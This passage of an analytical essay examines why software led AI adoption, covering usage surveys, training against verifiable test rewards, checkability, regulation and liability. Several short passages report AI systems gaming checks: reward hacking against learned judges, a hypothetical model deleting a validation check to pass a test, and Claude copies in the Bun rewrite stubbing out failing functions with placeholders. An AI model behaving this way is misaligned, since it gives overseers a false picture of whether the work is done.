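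All of these figures count anyone who uses AI, however little. A better measure is the share of working time spent using it. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate this share from how many days people used AI and how long they used it each day. Because respondents choose from ranges such as "1 to 4 hours", the estimate is the midpoint between the lowest and highest possible totals.

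In the second quarter of 2026, AI assisted 15.1% of hours in computer and mathematical jobs. Bick and colleagues put the share at 8.4% for business and financial jobs, so the computing share was 1.8 times as high. The share of workers who use AI is about 1.3 times as high in computing, and users there spend about 1.4 times as large a share of their working time on it.

Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share of computing workers who used AI rose from 53% to 73%, but the share of their hours spent using it hardly moved, from 9.2% to 9.7%. Business and financial workers' share of hours rose from 4.7% to 7.5%, which roughly halved the gap. Over the next two quarters, the share of hours rose by more than five points in computing and by one point in business. The timing fits the burst of agent adoption that Robbes and colleagues saw on GitHub in early 2026, but two quarters of noisy data can't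 establish the cause.

This measure may also miss part of what agents do, because respondents report the time they spend actively using AI. An autonomous agent that works for an hour while its user is at lunch might add only a couple of minutes to the reported time.

Gallup also counts users, but it asks how often they use AI. In its late 2025 poll of more than 22,000 US workers, reported by Fortune (2026), nearly half used AI at least a few times a year, about a quarter at least a few times a week, and 12% every day. By February 2026, half of workers used it and 28% used it at least weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. In Stack Overflow's mid-2025 survey, 79% of respondents used AI and 47% used it daily. Developers were less than twice as likely as other workers to use AI at all, but about four times as likely to use it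 every day. The comparison is rough because Stack Overflow's respondents are volunteers from many countries. Like the data on hours, though, it suggests that software's lead is larger when use is more intensive.

### What firms report

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, based on the bureau's regular survey of firms. Your AI Reference (2026), a website that summarised the results, reports that the information sector had the highest share of firms using AI, at 39.7%, compared with 33.9% in finance and insurance and 19.8% across all firms.

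The information sector is a poor stand-in for software. It includes film studios, newspapers and telephone companies, while firms that write custom software are counted under professional services and a bank's programmers under finance. Still, the figures show that the sector containing the big software publishers is only modestly ahead of finance.

The overall rate is low partly because it counts every firm equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, also weights firms by their number of employees. It reports that 18% of firms used AI, but those firms employed 32% of workers. Among very large firms, rates reached 50–60% in information, professional services and finance.

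Firms may also not know that their staff use AI. About 30% of financial firms reported using AI, while 63% of finance workers said they used it on the job, according to FindKnowDo's *Federal Reserve Board Tracks U.S. AI Adoption Rates*. Older Census figures are little help in judging how fast each sector adopted AI, because in November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its question from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

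### How 81% of doctors came to "use AI"

More than four in five American physicians use AI in their practices, according to *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, the American Medical Association's press release about its 2026 survey. Taken at face value, that would put doctors ahead of programmers.

The American Medical Association's full report, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), breaks down the headline figure of 81%. Of the 1,342 doctors who answered the question on use between January 15 and February 2, 72% had at least one use of AI in their practice, and another 9% were uncertain which AI tools their practice offered. The 2024 headline figure, in the American Medical Association's *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI*, also combined the 48% who used AI with the 18% who were unsure. The headline figures therefore exaggerate how many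 doctors use AI but understate the growth, because they rose by 15 percentage points while the share who reported using AI rose by 24.

The 72% still combines different uses, because it counts any doctor who chose at least one of 17. The most common was summarising medical research and standards of care, which tripled from 13% of doctors in 2024 to 39% in 2026. Writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes was second, at 30%. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor described this last use as doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion, but the association's term is "assistive diagnosis", which could cover other software as well.

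Diagnosis is much closer to the core of a doctor's job than billing codes are, which makes it a fairer comparison with software. About 17% of doctors use AI for diagnosis, while 60% of computer system designers use it to design systems. The two surveys used different methods, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but the gap is far too large for differences in wording to explain.

### Is the lead larger for agents?

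The size of software's lead depends mostly on what one counts:

| Source | What it counts | Software or computing | Other fields | Size of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau, as given by Your AI Reference, 2026 | Firms using AI | 39.7% (information sector) | 33.9% in finance, 19.8% overall | 1.2 times finance, twice the average |
| Bick and colleagues, second quarter 2026 | Workers using AI | 78% | 72% of managers, 45% of all workers | 1.1 times managers, 1.7 times the average |
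| Bick and colleagues, second quarter 2026 | Work hours assisted by AI | 15.1% | 8.4% in business and finance | 1.8 times |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Claude conversations, by what they produce | About a sixth | About a third produce written work | None |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Agents' tool calls | Nearly 50% | A few percent at most in each field named | Roughly ten times or more |

Software's lead is by far the largest among agents, but some of that lead comes from counting tool calls rather than tasks. If customer service makes up 4% of tool calls, for example, each coding task would need about twelve times as many calls as each customer service task for the two fields to have equal numbers of tasks. That is possible, since rewriting part of a program can take many more calls than looking up an order. So software's share being half of tool calls but a sixth of conversations doesn't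 show that its lead is three times as large among agents.

There are better reasons to think software's lead is larger. Coding moved from Anthropic's chat product to the API while other kinds of work stayed in chat. In Bick and colleagues' data, computing's lead in hours widened again just as agents were spreading. People also delegate more in a coding agent, even when they aren't writing code. Anthropic found that producing a blog post in chat or Cowork typically takes 13 exchanges with Claude, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. The people who work this way are mostly programmers, because Claude Code is a programmer's tool.

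Software's lead in agents is therefore probably several times larger than its lead in chatbots, though a precise figure would require asking workers in every occupation about agents. Bick and colleagues' main question is about generative AI in general, and by that measure most managers have already caught up with programmers, even if few have ever given an agent a whole task.

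## How much does it matter that code can be checked?

An AI agent working alone has to check its own work, and in software it can often do so by running the code. Many explanations of AI's fast spread in software therefore start with the fact that a machine can test the output quickly and easily. Dave Griffith, a software engineer with 35 years' experience, had expected software to be among the last fields that AI would transform, because a single typo can stop a program from working. In *Why Software Development Fell to AI First*, he argues that he had it backwards, because when a typo stops a program, the mistake shows up within seconds.

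Checks could have sped up adoption in two ways. During training, automatic tests let a model practise on code without a person marking the results. In use, tests and similar tools let a programmer easily find and undo the model's mistakes. A firm whose own program has no tests still benefits from a model that learned from other people's tests, but it has no easy way to tell whether the model's changes are right.

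### How a model practises on code

Language models first learn by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text, including public code. This teaches a model to write code that looks like what people write, whether or not it works. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks and receives a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For chatbots, the reward has often come from people's preferences, or from a second model that predicts them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from a fixed check, such as whether a program compiles and passes its tests. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) credits the method's name to Lambert and colleagues in 2024.

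The postcode bug from earlier could serve as a training task:

1. Trainers take the shop's repository as it stood before the fix, the written complaint, and some tests that fail on the old code and pass on the corrected code.
2. The model gets the repository and the complaint, usually without those tests. It looks for the fault, edits the files and submits a change.
3. A program runs the tests and returns a reward. In the minimal version printed in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, and code that takes longer than three seconds also gets 0.
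4. The model makes many attempts at the same task, and the training process strengthens whatever it did in the successful ones.
5. The trainers restore the repository to its original state and move on to another task.

GRPO, a common way of doing the fourth step, compares each attempt with the others at the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's own reward, then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Suppose the model tries the postcode bug 64 times and 16 attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing attempt scores (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about 1.7, and each failing one scores (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about −0.6. Training then makes the choices in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. If all 64 pass or all 64 fail, every reward equals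 the average and the model learns nothing, so trainers need tasks that the model can solve only some of the time.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes the training of an Nvidia model. In each round of training on software tasks, the model made 64 attempts at each of 16 tasks, and compilers and tests scored all 1,024 attempts without human help. At that rate, a thousand rounds would produce about a million attempts.

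The Chinese company DeepSeek made this kind of training famous in 2025. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes how its models tried different approaches to maths and code problems and received 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey first published in 2024, DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network to judge the answers at this stage. Under heavy training, a model may learn to get high scores from such a judge without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek added learned judges only later, to train for helpfulness and safety, where no fixed check exists.

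### Does ease of checking predict what AI learns?

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* turns this into a general prediction. Wei, an AI researcher, starts from the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Other tasks are the reverse: fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can invent a diet in a minute, but finding out whether it works would take years. His "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how checkable the task is. He lists five conditions:

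- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- a check takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the result of the check closely tracks real quality;
- solutions can be ranked from better to worse, as well as marked right or wrong.

Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. Checking unfamiliar code by reading it is tedious, but once someone has written good tests, anyone can check a new solution quickly. Programmers had spent decades on this kind of preparation for their own benefit.

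He words his claim more strongly than his evidence supports. He notes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks that researchers have proposed, and that nearly all the popular ones are easy to check. But he also says that a hard-to-check benchmark would be unlikely to become popular. The benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks, and we can't use them to measure how much worse AI is at such tasks.

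Code doesn't fully meet his conditions either. Tests either pass or fail, so an attempt that finds the cause of a bug but makes a small mistake in the fix gets the same 0 as one that edits the wrong file. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, had a model compare its own attempts that had the same result, and gave small extra rewards for better debugging. This improved its scores on two sets of real programming tasks, so the pass/fail reward had been leaving out useful information about the quality of the attempts.

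The condition about real quality is harder to meet. Suppose the only test for the postcode bug checks that the app accepts "SW1A 1AA". A model could pass by deleting the postcode check altogether, so that the app accepts anything. *CodeMidas* (2026), which describes a system for building training tasks, cites earlier studies in which wrong programs passed the original tests but failed more thorough ones. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes screening training tasks for both faults by checking whether the tests enforced the requested behaviour and whether the task description justified everything the tests required.

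Even with perfect tests, training against them could explain only part of software's lead. Researchers were experimenting with this method by 2022, but it became prominent only in 2024 and 2025. By the end of 2024, AI was already writing about 29% of new Python functions in the US, mostly through autocomplete and chat. Those early tools depended much more on the amount of public code available for training. Griffith counts this as a separate cause, along with the fact that code is text. In *Coding Agents Are Outliers*, Haldar adds that programmers have also written down how they test, review and release software, whereas in many fields such knowledge exists only in experts' heads. Training against tests better explains the agents that followed in 2025, which have to get through many steps in a row without going wrong.

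### The same error rate, with cheap and expensive checks

Long before AI, programmers had built tools to catch their mistakes. A compiler translates code into a form the computer can run and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. Type checkers catch errors such as treating a name as a number, and linters flag patterns that often cause bugs. Tests run the code and compare the results with the expected ones. Version control lets a team reverse a bad change in minutes.

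An agent can use all of these while it works, but a person still has to review the result. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in June that a skilled reviewer almost always found something unsatisfactory in the result and had to prompt the agent again. He still found the agents useful. Cook (2024) writes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that an unreliable solution is acceptable if checking it is far easier than producing it.

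An example with invented figures shows how much ease of checking matters. A programmer can fix a bug in an hour, and an analyst can write a short briefing in an hour from sources she knows well. Each can instead spend five minutes instructing an AI that gets the job wrong 30% of the time, then throw away a wrong result and do the work by hand. The programmer can check the AI's fix in five minutes by running tests and reading a few lines. The analyst needs three hours to check the AI's briefing because she has to trace every claim to a source.

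| Average time in minutes | Bug fix | Briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing the AI | 5 | 5 |
| Checking the result | 5 | 180 |
| Redoing it by hand (30% of 60) | 18 | 18 |
| Total with AI | 28 | 203 |
| Total without AI | 60 | 60 |

AI halves the programmer's time and more than triples the analyst's, although it fails equally often for both. It saves time only if instructing it and checking its work together take less time than the success rate multiplied by the time the job takes by hand. Here that is 70% of 60 minutes, or 42 minutes. Instructing takes 5 of those, so the check must take less than 37.

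The example assumes that people don't need to check their own work. If the analyst would spend three hours checking a briefing she wrote herself, the two times are much closer, at 240 minutes by hand and 257 with AI. When checks are quick, it also makes sense to try again instead of giving up. If each new attempt has the same 70% chance of success, the programmer needs about 1.4 attempts on average, or 14 minutes.

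The table leaves out mistakes that the check misses. Many of these are also easy to undo, because version control lets the team restore the old code. But restoring the code can't reverse the theft of a customer's password or recall an email the program sent to the wrong person.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun, a widely used set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs, is about as favourable a case as one could find. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). He wanted to stop recurring crashes and leaks caused by mistakes in managing memory, many of which Rust's compiler rejects. He estimates that the job would have taken three engineers about a year, and says they would never have done it. At Anthropic's public prices, the AI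 would have cost about $165,000.

Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model the company hadn't yet released. He is an interested party, but his account also lists the project's false starts and bugs in detail.

Sumner began with about three hours of conversation with Claude, which turned it into a written guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked through all 1,448. One copy translated each file, and at least two others, which saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, looked for faults. At this point none of the code worked. The compiler then listed about 16,000 errors, which the copies divided up and fixed. After that they ran Bun's tests and fixed the failures. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the code once every test passed on all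 six platforms he used, with none skipped or deleted.

This depended on the old program and its tests, which existed before the project started. The old program already contained an answer to almost every question about what the new one should do, down to obscure details. Sumner asked for a close translation, so a reviewer could set the old and new files side by side. The tests then showed whether the new program behaved like the old one. They made over a million checks on most platforms, and because they were written in TypeScript, they worked regardless of the language Bun itself used. Together, the program and its tests were a specification that Sumner and his team had built up over five years. A team starting a new product has neither, so it has to decide what the product should do before it can test for it.

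Even here, the AI sometimes passed a check without doing what the check was meant to ensure. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, some copies of Claude replaced the functions that didn't compile with empty placeholders. He stopped this by telling the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The project took much more than one person typing a request and waiting, and Willison, assessing it from outside in a July 2026 post, called it "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering".

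The tests also missed some bugs. By July, Sumner knew of 19 that the translation had introduced, all since fixed. In one, a placeholder value left in the code cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects exceeded but the tests evidently never had. In another, a line that looked almost the same in both languages ran in every Zig version but was left out of the finished Rust version, so a feature worked for Bun's developers but broke for some users. Nineteen bugs is few for a program this size, and the new version also fixed 128 old ones. But even after all the tests passed, Sumner didn't rely on them alone. His team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and set up a system that feeds Bun's parsers unusual input around the clock, which led to about 15 more fixes.

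### Code that passes its tests but would not be accepted

Most projects have less thorough tests than Bun. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how often code that passes a benchmark's tests would satisfy a project's maintainers, the people who look after it (*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects, with automated tests to decide whether an AI has solved each one. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models, without knowing who or what had written each one. Of these pull requests, 265 had passed the tests.

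The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had merged years before, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests would still have failed review. Averaged over the five models, the maintainers' score was 24 percentage points below the test score.

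Some rejections were for style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which matter because other people will have to read and change the code later. In others, the change broke other code or didn't solve the problem, even though it passed the tests. It was much less common for a valid solution to fail the tests. Maintainers reviewed AI solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid solution to only one of those issues.

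The study is an imperfect guide to current agents. The models had one attempt and, unlike human contributors, couldn't respond to comments. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems and doesn't claim that the models are incapable of passing review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and the complaints were already becoming milder from one Claude model to the next, so today's agents would probably do better.

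The human baseline is less likely to go out of date. Experienced maintainers rejected nearly a third of the changes that their own projects had once accepted, though they rated most of them as nearly ready. Wei's condition, that everyone agrees on what a good solution is, holds for whether a test passes but apparently not for whether code is good enough to keep.

### How much agent-written code developers keep

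*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary work instead of benchmarks. Its data are records of developers' sessions with coding agents, collected from public repositories whose owners had installed a logging tool called Entire. The tool records the conversation and notes which lines of each commit came from the agent and which from a person.

The most widely quoted results are from the first release, in April 2026, in which only 44% of agent-written code survived into commits. Narayanan and Kapoor cited this in June, together with a finding that "vibe-coded" commits introduced security vulnerabilities at nine times the human-only rate. In the September release, which has three times as many sessions, 59% of agent-written code survived and the vulnerability rate was 3.8 times the human-only rate. Agents may have improved in between, but the sample also grew from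 205 repositories to 707, and the share of sessions that used Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%. The results are best treated as provisional because they changed so much in five months.

People deleted about 30% of the agents' code before committing, and most of the other lost code was lines that the agent or the developer had rewritten. A discarded draft wastes little time if the developer can quickly see that it is wrong. The share of code that survives is also a poor measure of quality. It was higher when the agent wrote practically everything (65%) than when people and agents wrote code together (56%), and Baumann and colleagues point out that users who let the agent write practically everything may have looked less closely at the code.

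Baumann and colleagues found that vibe-coded commits added 0.47 Semgrep findings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing and 0.12 when people wrote all the code. Semgrep is a program that searches code for known risky patterns, and they ran it before and after each commit to count vulnerabilities. They classed a session as vibe coding if the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines, which was true of 41% of sessions. Users in these sessions objected to or corrected the agent after nearly half of their prompts, about as often as everyone else, so this was not the unsupervised work that people often mean by the term.

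A finding is a warning and may not be a flaw that an attacker could exploit. A third of the findings came from a single rule about how projects refer to outside components in their automation. Developers may also have agents write different kinds of programs than they write themselves, which may explain some of the gap.

The developers in the data chose to install a new tool and publish their sessions, so they are early adopters. Entire's own repository accounts for 16% of the sessions. The data doesn't include private company code. It also leaves out sessions in which the developer abandoned all of the agent's work, which probably makes the agents look more efficient than they are.

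*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* avoids some of these problems by giving 12 agents the same 186 tasks. The best agent produced working code 57% of the time, but only 11.8% of its solutions were secure, and adding security hints to the instructions helped little. Human developers had once made a security mistake in every one of these tasks, so we can't infer much about ordinary code from these figures. But they do show that an agent's code can pass functional tests and still be insecure.

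### Which parts of the work a machine can check

Wei gives Instagram's website as an example of something that takes years to build but that any layperson can check quickly. A layperson can see that the photos load, but not whether a stranger could read her private messages or whether engineers will be able to change the code next year without breaking it.

| Question about a change | How a team can find out |
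|---|---|
| Does it compile and run? | A machine answers in seconds or minutes |
| Does it pass the tests? | A machine answers in minutes, once someone has written the tests |
| Is it secure? | Scanners find known patterns; the rest takes expert review, deliberate attacks or time |
| Can others maintain it? | Maintainers judge, and they often disagree |
| Is it what the user wanted? | Someone has to ask the user, or release it and see |

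Developers can automate more of the checking. Semgrep automates a small part of security checking, and every new test automatically checks a small part of what users want. But someone must first work out what to test for. Where no test exists, a person has to read the code, so writing code faster can mean longer waits for human review.

Checkable output explains some kinds of AI use better than others. It can't be necessary for AI use in general, because public relations specialists are about as likely as software developers to use AI at work, and no machine can test a press release. A specialist can read a draft in two minutes and decide whether she likes it, so her check is as easy as the programmer's. But AI can't do that check without her. An agent can't run a press release to see whether it succeeds, and a model can't be trained overnight on a million automatically checked press releases,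 as it can on code or mathematical proofs. That would help explain why software's lead is probably much larger for agents than for AI use in general.

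## How much do light regulation and liability explain?

A programmer who has tested an AI's change can usually release it without asking anyone outside her company. Most programmers need no licence, most programs need no official approval before release, and software makers usually disclaim liability if a program fails. The MIT licence, which many open-source projects use, offers the software "as is", without warranty. The AI tools didn't need approval either, so GitHub could sell Copilot without first showing a regulator that it wrote safe code.

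In medicine, a US start-up that builds an AI system to screen photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease normally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration before selling it. By the end of 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,400 devices that use AI, according to *Vibe Medicine* (2026), a paper on AI agents in biomedical research. In law, the main rule applies to the person doing the work. With narrow exceptions, only a licensed lawyer may represent someone else in an American court. Lawyers can use a chatbot to draft a filing, but a company can't sell the chatbot as a replacement for a lawyer.

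Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this difference when they argue that AI is unlikely to cause mass layoffs elsewhere. It hasn't caused them in software, where regulation is light, so they expect most other professions to be even better protected. If light regulation is also the main reason programmers took up AI so fast, then software is a poor guide to AI adoption in medicine or law. Comparing the three fields can't show whether regulation is the main reason, because they also differ in how easy the work is to check. But some software is heavily regulated, so similar work can be compared under different rules.

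### Code for aircraft and medical devices

DO-178C is the leading standard for showing that an aircraft's software is safe enough to fly. Its five levels depend on what would happen if the software failed. RTI, which sells software for such systems, says that any software controlling safety-critical functions in a large airliner must meet the highest level, A.

If the postcode fix had been a change to an aircraft's software, the developer would have needed a written requirement for what the software should accept before she changed the code. She would then have needed a record of which lines meet the requirement and evidence that they do. Her code would also have had to follow a defined coding standard. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) points out that code from a language model has to meet that standard too.

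DO-178C also counts anything that generates code as a development tool, because it could introduce errors. According to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025), a team that wants to rely on a tool's output without fully checking it by hand must first qualify the tool under a companion document, DO-330, by showing that it works consistently and reliably. A language model that can answer the same request differently each time would probably struggle to qualify. An aviation team may therefore let an agent write code, but it still has to do all the checking itself.

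Medical-device software has a similar standard, IEC 62304. It covers planning, requirements, design, coding, testing, release, maintenance and risk management, with an audit trail from each requirement to its tests, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy for drug and device companies. Teams must document more of this when a failure could cause greater harm. BioT, which sells technology to device makers, advises that a company using AI as a coding assistant is still shipping conventional software and still has to prove that it controlled the process. A second edition of the standard, with guidance on AI, was still a draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026).

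So neither standard forbids AI-written code, but both make writing code a smaller part of the job. In the earlier hypothetical example, a bug fix took 60 minutes by hand and 28 minutes with AI. If the rules add three hours of documented review and testing, whether or not AI wrote the code, the job takes 240 minutes by hand and 208 with AI. The programmer still saves 32 minutes, but that is 13% of the job instead of 53%.

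### Do programmers in safety-critical fields use AI less?

The evidence on this is thin. There seem to be no published figures on AI adoption for certified aviation software or for programmers in government. *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (2026) describes a system in which language models draft requirements for aircraft software, so engineers are at least experimenting, but it doesn't show how many use AI.

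Embedded software is the code inside cars, machines and other devices. Black Duck (2025), a company that sells software-security tools, reported that nearly nine in ten organisations in this field used AI coding assistants. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 90% of software professionals who used AI in Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025), because it counts organisations rather than people, and an organisation with a single user could be included. In the Black Duck survey, 39% of respondents said that only certain developers had permission to use the assistants. Much embedded software also isn't safety-critical.

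*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb et al., 2026) describes a trial of an AI assistant for safety-critical code at the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO, where colleagues must review every change, trace it to a requirement and check it against industry standards before anyone can commit it. Researchers from Amazon's cloud division and AUMOVIO built the assistant, which could generate code, edit it, or check it against a set of rules. Nine developers used it on live projects for two weeks. They reported using the checking tool most, and they ran it on their own code as well as the AI's. Strict rules may have made AI more attractive for checking, because they required so much of it.

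The trial covered only nine people over two weeks, so it is weak evidence about the whole industry, and the team that built the assistant also ran the trial. According to the study, AI might also spread slowly here because car software follows conventions that are rare in public code, so models have had few examples to learn from. Zinovyeva and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Umer in which four popular AI tools, including ChatGPT and Copilot, produced no code that met the MISRA C++ coding standard by default. If someone did find low adoption in safety-critical software, the cause could be a lack of training data rather than regulation.

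The clearest sign of a delay comes from medical devices. In a survey reported by the trade magazine 24x7, only 24% of device makers used AI in their "product processes", far behind high-tech firms. Strict regulation and concerns about data privacy contributed to the delay. However, "product processes" covers much more than programming, and Propel Software, which commissioned the survey, has a commercial interest in the subject.

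### Banks adopted AI coding quickly

Banks answer to regulators too, but those regulators mostly supervise how a bank manages its risks and don't approve each program. This kind of regulation doesn't seem to have stopped banks from adopting AI. Kell (2026), in *How bottom-line focused financial firms are finding ROI in AI*, counts financial firms among corporate America's most aggressive adopters. FXC Intelligence, a research firm, found 13 banks that had publicly reported using AI to write or audit code, and 11 of them had also published productivity gains. Thirteen banks also reported using AI for sales, and 13 for risk work, but only eight had published gains from sales and six from risk work. FXC Intelligence suggests that gains in coding may be easier to measure or to present to investors.

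The most direct comparison comes from DX, a company that measures software teams' work for its customers. Reock's *AI-assisted engineering* analysed data from nearly 500 companies between October 2025 and February 2026. It found that 92.7% of developers used AI coding tools at least monthly, and that adoption was higher in non-technology companies than in technology companies, particularly in regulated industries. Reock notes that such companies may move more slowly, but that they introduce tools in a planned way, with training and clear rules.

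This result is the opposite of what we would expect if light regulation were the main cause of fast adoption. It deserves only moderate weight because Reock gives no figures by sector and DX's customers are companies that already pay to monitor their developers.

Regulation may still affect what programmers can do with the tools. Reock's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 financial companies merged the fewest pull requests per engineer, after adjusting for complexity, and attributes this to compliance requirements. But healthcare companies merged the most, ahead of software companies. Perhaps many programmers in healthcare work on billing or scheduling, where the rules for medical devices don't apply. The financial companies may also have been slow before they had AI.

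*Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026) gives a less favourable picture, in which regulated companies often get stuck in a "pilot trap", where they try out AI tools but can't move to full use because the tools lack the necessary security and compliance features. The paper is a case study of a product meant to solve this problem, so it may overstate the problem. This picture doesn't necessarily conflict with DX's figures, since a developer who uses AI once a month in a pilot counts as a user.

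### Companies have approval steps of their own

*Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (PYMNTS, November 2026) reported that Goldman Sachs had restricted Anthropic's and GitHub's coding tools largely to engineers and quantitative specialists, while BNY, another large American bank, let all staff build with AI. Both banks answer to the Federal Reserve, so regulation alone can't easily explain why they treated other staff differently.

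Companies that no regulator supervises closely have similar checks. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from 718 firms to study what happens after a firm adopts AI coding tools. Before adopting one, a firm typically gathers information, gets approval from its security and legal staff, and runs a small pilot. How long this takes varies widely between firms.

Chen and Stratton use these differences. If one firm's approval takes longer than another's for reasons unrelated to how fast either is growing, the firm still waiting shows roughly what would have happened to the other without AI. The delays also matter for the slow-diffusion view, because software firms had to get through some of the organisational steps that should slow a new technology, and AI still spread quickly.

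One reason may be that developers can use AI without their employers' approval. Reock found that developers with no recorded use of their company's AI tools still reported, on average, that AI had written 22% of their merged code. Some of these records may be incomplete, but he takes the figure as a sign that many developers use personal accounts. A developer who opens a chatbot in her browser doesn't have to wait for the legal department, although she may be exposing the company's data.

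### Two European laws raise the cost of mistakes

The European Union is making software companies liable for more of the harm their products cause. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. (Some guides say December 10, but the law firm Reed Smith notes that the EU has since corrected the text.) Manufacturers will be liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and for the first time this covers software, whether on its own or inside a device, according to Inside Privacy. Reed Smith adds that manufacturers can't use a contract to escape liability, and that failing to provide security updates can count as a defect.

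Suppose an agent writes an update for a home heating controller, and a mistake in it makes the boiler overheat and burn someone. If the update was defective, the maker must pay, even if its staff reviewed the code carefully and its terms of use disclaimed all liability. The same rule applies whether a person or an AI wrote the faulty line. The law firm Jones Day (2026) warns that a substantial update can also bring an old product under the new rules.

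But under the directive, individuals can claim for things like injury, damaged property and lost personal data, while companies can't claim for lost business. The directive also exempts open-source software developed outside commercial activity. The maker of the shop's app would owe nothing under it for the bug that rejects postcodes, or for many other ordinary bugs.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and devices that connect to other devices or networks. Since September 11, 2026, their makers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are exploiting. They must give an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 (European Commission, *Cyber Resilience Act*). The reporting requirement also applies to products already on the market (Skadden, *Get Ready*, 2026). From December 11, 2027, new products must also meet security requirements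 and undergo an assessment, which the maker can carry out itself in most cases.

These duties could be difficult for a company that releases code its staff have barely read. If attackers find a flaw in it, the company has three days to work out what an agent wrote and report the problem. But the law has probably influenced few adoption decisions so far. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey by two open-source organisations in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the law.

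Neither law restricts using AI to write code. Together they may provide a better test of the liability explanation than any survey so far. If weak liability was an important reason for fast adoption, companies that sell consumer products in Europe should start using agents more cautiously than companies that write software only for themselves.

### Did light regulation cause fast adoption?

Light regulation can't explain why adoption began when it did, because a lack of rules gives people no reason to use a tool that doesn't save them time. Programmers had the same freedom in 2019, when AI wrote almost none of their code. Light regulation also doesn't set programmers apart from every other office worker. Public relations specialists need no licence or official approval either, and they are about as likely as developers to use AI, but the evidence on agents suggests that they rarely hand it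 whole tasks.

Light regulation probably mattered most because it let programmers try each generation of tools as soon as it came out. If every new version had needed the kind of authorisation that an AI system for screening retinas needs, many programmers might still be waiting for agents. Light regulation therefore allowed fast adoption, but it didn't give programmers a reason to adopt the tools. Without figures for aviation and government, it is unclear how much the strictest existing rules slow adoption.

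## How much do the users and sellers of the tools explain?

Light regulation left programmers free to use AI, but they also had to want to use it, and companies had to build tools they wanted. People often say that programmers adopted AI readily because they are good with technology. By October 2023, GitHub (2023) was calling developers the first group to adopt AI at work, although it was also selling them a coding tool.

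The claim is that programmers can install and adapt a tool themselves, that they change tools often, and that AI first reached them inside editors they already used. All of this is true to some extent. Users run many coding agents by typing commands at the command line, which programmers do every day and most other office workers never do. Programmers can also drop a tool quickly. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a mid-sized software company whose developers were using Cursor in early 2025. Claude Code arrived around the middle of the year and soon became the main tool, and by February 2026 the company had dropped Cursor. In LeadDev's *You bought the AI tool. Are your engineers using it?* (2026), one engineering leader described engineers who bypassed the approved tools to find something better.

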